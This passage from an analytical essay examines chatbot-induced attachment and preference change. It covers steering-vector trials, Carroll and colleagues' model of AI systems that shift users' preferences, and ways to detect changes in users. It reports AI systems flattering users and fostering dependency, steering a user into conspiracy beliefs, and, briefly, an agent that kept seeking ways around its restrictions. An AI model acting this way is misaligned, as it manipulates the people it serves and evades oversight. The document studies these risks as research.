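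The study did not find that people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent less time with others, felt less understood by them, or were less humble about their own opinions than the neutral group. Three weeks of flattery seems to have changed how people felt about their social lives but not what they did. It is unknown whether their behaviour would change after a year.

The chatbot in this trial kept no memory between conversations, yet people felt more understood by it as the weeks went by. The change must have come from the users, so resetting a chatbot's memory doesn't reset the user's side of the relationship.

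### Dose and repetition

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating the causes. The study used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to strengthen or weaken relationship-seeking behaviour, which included humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. Five versions of one model, Llama‑3.1‑70B, ranged from cold and formal (−1) to intensely friendly (+1).

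In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, the friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. But people felt sadder when conversations with the friendlier versions ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference in attachment grew over the month. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

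Attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of +0.5 rather than at the highest setting, which put some people off. A limit that capped friendliness at +0.8, for example, would still allow the setting that produced the most attachment.

In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to the model once and answered questions a month later. A single conversation with a friendlier version did not significantly change how much they wanted AI companionship in future, while a month of conversations in the other trial raised this by nearly 6 points. This suggests that friendliness has this effect only over repeated conversations. Kirk and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between the two trials, which makes the evidence a little weaker.

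Two null results matter as much as the positive ones. Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Giving the model access to earlier conversations also had little effect on most outcomes, although people clearly noticed it. Memory may therefore be a weaker cause of attachment than it seems, at least over a month of short conversations. The result might differ for a chatbot that had remembered someone's divorce for two years.

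Some influence happens quickly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. A limit on how the interaction develops would come too late to prevent harm from a single piece of bad medical advice.

### Nobody has varied capability alone

The table shows how each study dealt with the three explanations. It splits the second explanation into length and manner, because researchers randomised manner much more often than length.

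| Study | More capable model | Longer interaction | Warmer or more agreeable manner | More vulnerable user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Changed over time, along with much else | Single conversations only | Not varied | Correlation |
| Mehta and colleagues | Not compared | Order of messages | Not varied | No unharmed comparison group |
| Dohnány and colleagues | One model | Ten turns | Set by the researchers | Simulated |
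| Fang and colleagues | One model | Correlation | Randomised | Correlation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Not varied | Same schedule for all chatbot groups | Randomised | General population |
| Kirk and colleagues | One model | Compared, but not randomised | Randomised | General population |

In trials by Ibrahim's and Kirk's groups, changing a chatbot's manner while keeping its capability the same changed how people felt. This counts against relying on capability thresholds for this kind of harm, since two models with identical test scores could affect their users quite differently. But because the trials didn't vary capability, they can't show that it is unimportant. To test that, researchers would have to compare a weaker and a stronger model with the same manner.

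Comparing old and new products wouldn't show whether harm depends on capability, because newer models tend to be more capable and also differ in how they treat users. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behavior was higher in newer models, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. If users of the latest chatbot turned out to be more attached to it, the reason could be either its capability or its relationship-seeking behavior.

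A better trial would steer a small and a large model to the same friendliness and randomly assign people to use one of them for one week or for eight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attachment is 30 with the small model and 32 with the large one after one week, and 40 and 55 after eight. Capability would then add 2 points after one week and 15 after eight. Capability and longer interaction would each increase the effect of the other, so it would make no sense to ask which one was responsible. Researchers can't assign vulnerability at random, but they could measure it at the start and check whether the results differ for the people most at risk.

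Existing trials show that attachment doesn't require the most capable models. Kirk and colleagues describe their model as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems, yet it changed how people felt within a month. A capability threshold set near the frontier would not have applied to it.

### The largest harms still need a capable model

A defender of capability thresholds can accept all of this and reply that these studies concern the wrong harms. For harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework covers, capability limits how much harm is possible. A model that can't write a working cyberattack won't produce one even after a year of conversation. Astra broke into a hardened browser in testing without forming a relationship with a user, so a reminder to take a break would not have prevented it.

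Capability also affects how far an interaction can go. The OpenAI agent that kept looking for ways around its restrictions could do so only because it could work alone for very long periods. A weaker model would have stopped early or lost track of the task. So some harms that build up step by step still depend on a jump in capability.

More capable systems might also be more influential in ordinary conversation. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious predicted the shift less well. If people defer to systems that seem intelligent, improving a system could also make its wrong answers more influential. This evidence is indirect, because a chatbot can seem more intelligent than it is. Persuasion experiments comparing weaker and stronger models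 could test whether capability increases influence.

The best reply to the view that harm depends on capability is that capability is necessary for these harms but rarely sufficient. An agent that can empty a bank account is no danger to someone who has never given it access, and people tend to give more access to systems that have served them well. In gradual disempowerment, too, the danger comes from how much control people hand over. The capability view is weakest for attachment and false beliefs, which small models can already encourage.

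### Catastrophe is outside these studies

None of this research tests the claim about the largest harms. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because a chatbot shouldn't empower them. Capability thresholds for weapons and hacking mainly concern these users. The 0.076% figure therefore doesn't measure how often someone asks Claude for help with an attack, or how often Claude gives it.

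The trials are also too small to detect rare events. Even if none of the 2,028 people in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had come to grave harm, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at 3 divided by 2,028, or about one person in 700. Among ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, that rate would mean over a million people. The real risk may be far lower, but a trial of this size couldn't show that. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants throughout, which makes grave harm less likely than it is for someone alone with a companion app.

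A much larger trial would help with harms that affect one user at a time, such as a psychotic episode, but not with a catastrophe that happens once and affects everybody, because there is no rate to measure before the first case. For such a catastrophe, developers have to rely on threat models and tests of what a system could do, even though these tests leave out almost everything about the people who will use it.

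## Which version of the user should a limit protect?

A catastrophe is clearly harmful, but it is much harder to say whether a chatbot has harmed someone by changing what they want. A limit on such changes therefore needs a standard of harm. The user's own opinion is an unreliable standard, because a system that can change what people want can also change what they think of those changes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her bad habits, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. The Alice who made the request might have been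 horrified. If a company asked her at the end whether the assistant had harmed her, she would say no.

### Ratings that change with the person

Developers usually represent what a person wants as one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action the system could take. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic reward model, in which the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, a combination of preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions affect the outside world and may also change the person's cognitive state.

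Every version of the person can score every action, including actions that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, a person when sober can judge whether they should be offered a drink when drunk, and when drunk they can disagree. The model contains all these scores but doesn't specify which ones the system should maximise. If no course of action is best according to every version, somebody has to choose whose scores count.

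In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state. The two versions of Bob score these actions very differently:

| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was originally | +10 | −100 |
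| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

If the designer adds up the ratings as Bob gives them, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 because the original Bob rates it. Bob has changed by the next step, so each later one scores 100. Over *H* steps, constant influence scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing scores 10*H*. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influence scores higher over three steps (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100).

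Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which the influence can't be undone. If influencing the person would make their long-run average rating higher than it could ever be otherwise, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence them.

Making the system plan only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it would encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

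One argument for adding up the ratings, that Bob is better off because he is enjoying himself more, assumes that 100 points from one version of him mean the same as 100 points from another. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where this assumption leads to an absurd result. The original person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while the influenced person gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both versions would rather be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving the person alone scores 50, and influencing them until the last step scores 185, because the influenced person gives higher ratings to everything.

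### Locking in a bad start

The designer could instead use only the initial Bob's ratings. Writing θ for Bob's cognitive state, *s* for the situation and *a* for the system's action, the two totals are

$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)$$

The first uses Bob's current ratings, which change as he does, while the second always uses his ratings from time 0. At time 0 Bob rates every conspiracy theory −100, so the second system never shows him one.

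This works only because Bob started in a good state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers, it will try to draw him back in, whatever he now says. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him in that state, he would ask for more of the same. In their more ordinary example, Charlie's therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns for as long as he uses it.

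Personalised assistants in general may have this weakness. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation targets the preferences a system currently infers, and so fails to account for changes in the user.

Following a user's initial preferences doesn't prevent a system from influencing the user. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that follows his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet.

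### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgement the system should satisfy.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Influence it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Any that later ratings repay | Converts Bob over three or more steps |
| Final | The person at the end | Any that leaves them approving | Converts Bob even in one step |
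| Initial | The person at the start | Any the first version would want | Locks in a bad start; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | The versions they would have become without the system | Any those versions would want | Can't improve on the natural course; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with their natural course left unchanged | None | Often leaves nothing to do; rules out teaching and therapy that change people |
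| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Any that pays at once | Serves clickbait; keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged | One version the designer picks | Any that version would want | The designer may pick wrongly; can still lead away from the chosen version |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could become | Only what no version rates below doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

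The natural-shifts notion resembles one of the safe shifts that the 2022 study of recommenders used as a baseline. The final notion is close to a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished replies and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who has just read a flattering or overconfident reply judges it after it has already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because it treats a rater's opinion of one reply as a small change of preferences.

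The last notion, ParetoUD, is the most cautious. The system may influence someone only if every version of that person rates the outcome at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This sometimes allows useful help. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

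For Bob, it permits only inaction. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that this notion would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, because inaction always satisfies it. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is too conservative, but add that if a system cannot do anything unambiguously good, its makers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either permits undesirable influence or is too averse to risk, and that there may be no straightforward solution. One example is enough to show that a notion can fail, but the examples don't show how often each would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also say that their verdicts on which influence is undesirable are open to dispute, and that people help friends whose wishes change without any theory of which wishes count.

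Another example shows why a better formula probably wouldn't help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once she is exercising, she rates nudges +100 and being left alone −100. Bob's ratings are the same, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the ratings has to treat the two cases alike, so the difference between them must come from information the ratings leave out.

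### What philosophers say about changing desires

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts theories of self-interest into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires throughout their life. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

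The first two kinds give a system that can change people an easy way to succeed. In Parfit's best-known objection to simply adding up fulfilled desires, someone injects you with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you want another dose every morning, and leaves you a lifetime supply. You would have a strong desire fulfilled every day, but it is hard to believe that the drug has improved your life. A companion chatbot that created a nightly urge to talk to it and then satisfied that urge would also score well if we only added up fulfilled desires.

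Happiness isn't obviously a better measure. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that would raise a contented person's lifetime well-being but make them abandon their career, goals and loved ones. It argues that taking the pill could be worse for someone who would prefer to keep their present attachments. The original Bob is in a similar position, because his −100 already accounts for the fact that he would enjoy the theories once he believed them.

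The literature on adaptive preferences gives a reason to doubt that a limit should protect people's earlier preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed preferences that change without people intending it. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Someone who finds it hard to make friends might likewise stop wanting them once a chatbot is always available.

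Such adaptation can also happen before a person uses any AI system. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that we can't take existing preferences at face value under structural inequality. Unequal treatment can shape what people want from work, or how far they stand up for themselves. Suppose a woman has learned never to ask for a pay rise, and her careers chatbot treats this as her preference. A limit that protected her initial preferences would forbid the chatbot from encouraging her to ask.

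The philosopher L. A. Paul challenges the assumption that any version of a person is well placed to judge a change to themselves. As Carroll and colleagues summarise *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Having a first child is the standard example, because people can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and becoming a parent changes what they value. The original Bob may be wrong about how bad it would be to become a conspiracy theorist, because he has never been one. The converted Bob has experienced life before and after the change, but his judgement may be a product of the conversion.

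Philosophers have proposed tests that avoid naming one correct version of the user. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and proposed that people should approve both before and after. His test would block Bob's conversion, but it would also block the nudge that gets Diana off the couch, because she objects beforehand.

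In earlier work, Pettigrew suggested giving each version of a person a weight and averaging their scores. With Bob's numbers, constant influence scores higher than inaction once the converted Bob has more than about 35% of the weight. A designer who considered the two versions equally important would therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues think the framework is a real advance but note that it is unclear how to choose the weights in practice.

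### Three replies, tried on Bob

A limit could avoid the dispute by protecting the user's basic needs and not their preferences. Bajcsy and Fisac's failure set already treats needs as constraints that no benefit can offset, and an objective list theory supports this, since people need food and medicine whether or not they currently want them. Suppose Bob comes to believe that the moon landings were faked. He keeps his job, pays his rent and makes friends on a forum, so the system hasn't crossed the limit. It would cross the limit if he stopped taking insulin because he thought doctors were part of the plot.

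This reply has the advantage that nobody has to decide which Bob is the real one. But it also permits his entire conversion until he stops taking insulin. A designer could add "holding roughly true beliefs" to the list of needs, but then the company would have to decide which beliefs are true, which would restart the argument about values.

Another reply is to judge the process of influence instead of its result. The system wronged Bob if it invented evidence or hid the case against a theory, even if he is now delighted, but not if it answered his questions honestly and he drew a foolish conclusion. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related distinction for people whose moral judgements change over time. An AI system should ideally follow later decisions if they reflect well-formed preferences, but it might ignore "illegitimate" changes. Telling the two apart requires knowing why people's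 judgements changed.

Kanwal and Tran develop this reply furthest. They want a person's preferences to change in a way that is coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering. To measure coherence, they divide preferences into layers (immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values), add up how far the layers conflict over time, and require the total to stay below a set tolerance. To measure endorsement, they ask how satisfied the person, in their final state, is with the whole course of events.

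A thoroughly converted Bob could pass both tests. His wants, goals and identity all center on the theory, so they hardly conflict, and his final self approves of everything that happened. Only the conditions on evidence and manipulation could protect him. Those conditions would rule out fabricated proof, but probably not a recommender that keeps offering genuine videos because he keeps clicking on them.

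The remaining reply is to ask for consent in advance. Before Bob uses the system, it asks whether he would accept being drawn into conspiracy theories, and he refuses. This gives the right result for Bob without requiring anyone else to judge his beliefs. It can also distinguish him from Diana, who might say, on a day when she has energy, that she wants nudges even when she is tired and complains. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the dynamic reward model can't directly express such a wish about how one's wishes should change.

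Consent in advance still favours the preferences Bob has when the system asks. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and honouring that request would entrench his beliefs. People also have good reasons to change their minds. Alice might recover from her health problems and want a burger, and it would be absurd for her assistant to hold her to an old instruction for ever.

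A sensible arrangement would let her cancel the instruction but delay the change by about a week, during which the assistant may not encourage her either way. In the model, a single step without influence returns Bob to his original state, so a short pause before asking him again would be enough. Real beliefs rarely fade that quickly, and a pause would help someone much less if all their friends now share the theory.

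### The charge of paternalism

Any of these limits may have to override what an adult says they want today. People convert to religions, leave marriages and take up strange causes, and other adults mostly let them. A critic could fairly ask why an AI company should have more say over Bob's beliefs than his sister does. Carroll and colleagues raise the same worry about Diana, who may be right to want to be left alone.

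If a trainer nudges Diana, it overrides what she wants when she is tired, but a rule against nudging would override her wish for help. A company that sets no limit is also choosing which version of its users to serve, and it usually favors what they want at the moment they click.

Limits on what the system does unprompted are also less open to the charge of paternalism than limits on what users may ask for. If a video service stops sending Bob ten unrequested conspiracy videos a night, he can still search for them. Blocking the search as well would be paternalistic, because it would keep him from videos he had chosen to look for.

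This line is harder to draw for a chatbot, because almost everything it writes answers a request. But Bob's question about the moon landings doesn't oblige it to agree with him. It can explain what believers claim and why nearly all experts reject it, then let him decide. If he asks it to stop mentioning the experts, it would refuse under a limit that protects the Bob of last month and comply under one that respects the Bob of today. Complying seems better when a false belief endangers nobody, as long as the chatbot doesn't start presenting the theory as true. If the belief is about his insulin, the chatbot should refuse, because both versions of Bob need to stay alive.

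## Can changes in users be measured in time?

Somebody has to notice that a user is changing early enough to respond, whichever version of the user the limit protects. This means the company has to measure the state of its users, or a regulator has to measure the state of society, because testing the model can't show how users are changing.

How soon a user must be measured depends on how fast the user is changing. The user in the earlier example acts on 70% of a chatbot's answers without checking them, and that share grows by 4 percentage points a week towards a limit of 80%. A company that surveyed its users every four weeks would next measure the share at 86%. A weekly survey would measure it at 74%, when the chatbot could still stop the growth.

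The company also needs to know whether the chatbot contributed to the change. Students may rely on it more in June simply because they have exams.

### The missing comparison group

To find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, researchers can compare its users with similar people who don't use it. This gets harder as the chatbot spreads, because fewer such people remain. Someone who avoids chatbots when all their colleagues use them probably differs from those colleagues in other ways too, and any of these could explain a difference in loneliness.

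A randomised trial deals with this problem because chance decides who gets which product. But Pappalardo and colleagues point out that a trial can never isolate its control group from the indirect effects of recommendations, because the treated users' choices influence people in the control group. Someone with no recommended videos in their feed can still hear about them from friends.

If the system learns from its users, the groups also affect each other through the training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a large platform recommended more recent content to some of its users. Those users consumed more of it. The control group did too, although the platform hadn't changed that group's algorithm, because it trained both groups' recommenders on the same data. The experimenters had assigned whole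 countries to each group, which makes influence between friends an unlikely explanation.

Suppose the new recommender raises people's consumption of recent content by 10 points, and the shared data raise the control group's by 4. The measured effect would then be only 6 points.

Shared data can even make the worse system look better. Imagine that recommender A always plays the song with the best record so far, while B sometimes tries an unfamiliar one. Alone, A can get stuck on a mediocre song, so B is the better system. In a trial with shared data, the data from B reveal which song is best, and A plays it without risking a bad one. A gets the higher score, so the company gives it to everybody, and then no system tries unfamiliar songs any more. Li and colleagues suggest checking for this by giving the apparent winner to more users in steps. If overall performance falls, the trial probably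 picked the wrong system.

The company could keep the two groups' data separate, but each system would learn from less data and the engineers would have to maintain two of everything. It could also switch all its users back and forth between the systems. That works badly for measuring lasting changes in users, because the effects of the first system carry over into the second period.

Without a good comparison group, researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same product. Pappalardo and colleagues' survey covers many studies of whether YouTube's recommender radicalises people. One analysed 330,000 videos from 349 channels and found that recommendations led from milder to more extreme content. Another looked at 800 political channels and found that the recommender favoured mainstream ones. A test with 100,000 automated accounts found more recommendations from extremist and conspiratorial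 channels, especially for accounts that imitated very right-wing users. But a study of 310,000 people's browsing histories found little evidence of radicalisation.

Studies of Facebook also conflict. A study of 10 million users found that their own choices did more than the recommender to limit the political news they saw. A later study of 208 million users found that the recommender made the narrowing worse.

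Pappalardo and colleagues attribute the contradictory findings about radicalisation to differences in data, platforms and methods. The methods also measure different things. An automated account shows what YouTube offers to someone who clicks according to a script, while a browsing history shows what people watched, including videos they would have found anyway. Neither method shows what the same people would have watched without the recommender.

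### Five ways to observe users

| Instrument | What it can see | How late | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What people type into one product | Minutes to days | High, because a person or a model reads private conversations |
| Repeated surveys | What people notice and are willing to report | Days to months | Moderate, because people choose what to disclose |
| Randomised withholding | The average effect of a product or feature | Weeks to years | Depends on how researchers measure the outcome |
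| Simulated users | What the designers' assumptions imply | Before release | Low, unless the simulation learns from real conversations |
| Aggregate signals | Shifts across all users | Days to months | Lower, if the company doesn't keep individual records |

Conversation logs are the quickest way to observe real users. They show that someone accepted an answer, but not whether they checked it elsewhere or acted on it. The study of Claude conversations couldn't follow individuals over time. To do that, a company would have to keep conversations for longer and link them to a person, which intrudes much more on their privacy.

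Some of the data also belong to other companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information available after release into data on how a model is integrated and used, data on the use of particular applications, and reports of impacts and incidents. A developer whose model runs inside another company's companion app may see very little of how that app affects people.

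Surveys can cover life away from the product, but people may not know they have changed. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) warns that users may become more confident, or more ready to act, without realising it. Someone who stopped checking the AI's answers months ago might sincerely report that they are careful.

Frequent surveys also take a lot of effort to answer. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. A rise in restlessness set off an alarm for 68.3% of those whose symptoms returned and 26.3% of the others. The participants answered questions on their phones five times a day for four months, which produced over 500 observations per person, and few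 people would answer questions that often for a chatbot company.

Randomly withholding a system from some users gives the best evidence of whether it changes them. In one of the trials that Pappalardo and colleagues describe, some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed instead of a personalised one around the 2020 US election. They spent less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content. Their political polarisation did not change significantly over three months. This is good evidence about the effect of three months without personalisation, but these people may have used a personalised feed for years beforehand. If it had already changed them, three months without it might not change them back.

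Outside researchers can seldom run such trials because they need the platform's cooperation. Companies may also withhold the results. Pappalardo and colleagues cite leaked documents showing that Meta had kept quiet about internal findings that Instagram harmed teenagers. Outsiders sometimes use natural experiments instead, such as a sudden surge of visitors to one product in an online shop. But *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015 study of natural experiments) notes that this method measures the effect of the recommendations for one product at a time, not of switching off the whole recommender.

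A chatbot company could create a comparison group by releasing a feature such as memory a year later in some randomly chosen regions. It would have to decide this before launch, because once everybody has the feature, nobody can measure people who never had it.

Developers can use simulated users before release without harming anyone. However, Pappalardo and colleagues caution that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected outcomes. That is a serious weakness when the goal is to limit unplanned changes. Every study of generative AI in their 2024 survey was a simulation.

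Aggregate signals could show shifts across a population without anyone reading individual conversations. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes tracking how fast people produce work, how much AI-generated wording and structure they reuse, how long an AI stays in a role, and how its output spreads from one setting to another. People would interpret the signals, and no software would act on them automatically. The abstract reports no test of whether these signals precede harm.

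Averages can also hide large changes in small groups. If 1% of users become 30 points more reliant and the rest don't change, average reliance rises by only 0.3 points. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting individual users' reports of problems and looking for patterns, which might reveal such a group. The approach is still largely hypothetical, and it relies on people noticing that something is wrong.

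### Early-warning signals from ecology

Ecologists also try to detect a change before it is obvious. A shallow lake can absorb fertiliser for years and then turn from clear to murky. Before some of these changes, the lake recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down.

A simple model shows why it happens. Let *x* be the lake's distance from its normal state, and let φ be the share of a disturbance that remains a day later:

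$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

σ² is the variance of the daily noise. If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one day. If φ rises to 0.9, the same loss takes more than six days. New disturbances then arrive before the old ones have faded, so they accumulate, and the variance is about four times as large. Each day also resembles the day before more closely, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. At the tipping point, φ reaches 1 and the lake no longer recovers.

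A chatbot user might behave similarly. Suppose someone relies on the chatbot more than usual during a busy week and returns to their usual habits two days later. A year later, after a similar week, returning takes them two weeks. Their reliance in an ordinary week may not have changed, but they are finding it harder to go back.

Early warning signals can work in engineered systems. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew drones with increasingly damaged propellers. The main drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage. Autocorrelation in its rotor speeds had already risen at 10% and 15%, even though a drone with 10% damage still flew almost normally. The signal doesn't show how far away the tipping point is, and it requires a reading from a healthy drone for comparison. For a chatbot user, that would mean a reading from before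 they started using the chatbot, which companies rarely have.

Ecologists have had successes too. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation both rose before the ecosystem changed.

But the signals appear only when something pushes a system slowly towards certain kinds of tipping point. A bereavement or an overnight model update could change a user without any slowing down beforehand. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) shows that variance and autocorrelation fall before some transitions. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) reports that whole classes of systems always give the warning signals but never reach a tipping point.

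Early warning signals have a poor record outside controlled experiments. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, and most did no better than chance. In monthly data, one version of a machine-learning model detected 92% of approaching transitions but correctly identified only 20% of the records with no transition ahead. When they rescaled the data, the same model detected 12% of the transitions and correctly identified 77% of the records without one.

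Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied ten beehives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Variance and autocorrelation in hive temperature scored between 0.32 and 0.53. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 to 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise figures, but in the team's simulations, too, the signals became reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, which is far too late for a beekeeper.

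Temperature was also an imperfect measure of colony health, because in some hives it stayed steady while the number of bees fell. Messages per day could be an equally misleading measure of a person's dependence on a chatbot.

Nobody appears to have tested critical slowing down on the users of an AI system. The closest large study, *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.67 million exercises by 9,401 students on an online mathematics platform and found the signals in 88.2% of students before they stopped practising. These signals are useful as a warning only if they are much rarer among students who carry on. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that looking only at systems known to have collapsed produces extra false positives, even when the collapses happened purely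 by chance.

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students talked to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. After each session, they rated their enjoyment and four other aspects of the relationship. Some sudden drops in the ratings were easier to predict from changes in a student's behaviour in earlier sessions than to detect during the session itself. This suggests that a system could notice trouble in advance, although the study didn't test for critical slowing down. A drop in ratings is also the wrong event to predict for most limits, since someone who is becoming dependent may well enjoy each session more.

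### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector struggles with a rare harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 1,000 users. A detector catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. This is what happens with 100,000 users:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not harmed | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
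| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only about one in twelve flagged users has been harmed. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 unharmed users.

How useful an alarm is depends on how many of the people it monitors are at risk. If half of a group of patients will relapse, 72% of the alarms from a system as accurate as Smit and Snippe's will be correct. Among 100,000 users of whom only 100 are at risk, the same system would flag 68 of those 100, along with more than 26,000 others.

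False alarms matter less if the response is mild. *Early warning signals* (2013) argues that many false alarms may be acceptable if missing a real collapse would do more harm. A chatbot that suggested a break to all 1,089 flagged users would do little harm to the 999 who didn't need one. Locking their accounts, or having staff read their conversations, would be much harder to justify.

A second test could help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 81 harmed users and about 10 others would fail both. But two models reading the same transcript would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second test should use different evidence, such as a conversation with the user.

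The company could watch the total number of flags instead of acting on individuals, but it might then mistake a rise in false flags for a rise in harm. If the number of harmed users doubled to 200, the total would rise only from 1,089 to 1,178. If that number stayed the same but the rate of false flags rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because of a new slang term, the total would rise to 1,189. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to check a random sample of flags by hand every time, and preferably some unflagged users as well.

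### Which measurements are good enough for a limit

The most dependable measurements are of the system's behavior. After every update, a company can run the same set of test conversations and count how often the chatbot endorses a delusion or discourages someone from seeing their friends. This takes hours and requires no private data. These counts don't measure changes in users, but trials have shown that a chatbot's manner affects how people feel, so some evidence supports setting a limit on them.

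Time spent, permissions granted and purchases made are also easy to measure as they happen. They can support a limit on exposure or on what an agent may do, but they can't show that a particular person is in trouble. In a workplace tool, an employer can measure how often people open a source or edit a draft before accepting it. This is a reasonable basis for limiting unchecked use, as long as people do their checking inside the tool.

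A company can use average loneliness or attachment among users to set a limit on releasing a feature if it delays the feature for a random group and surveys both groups. The results would take weeks or months, which is too slow for frequent updates.

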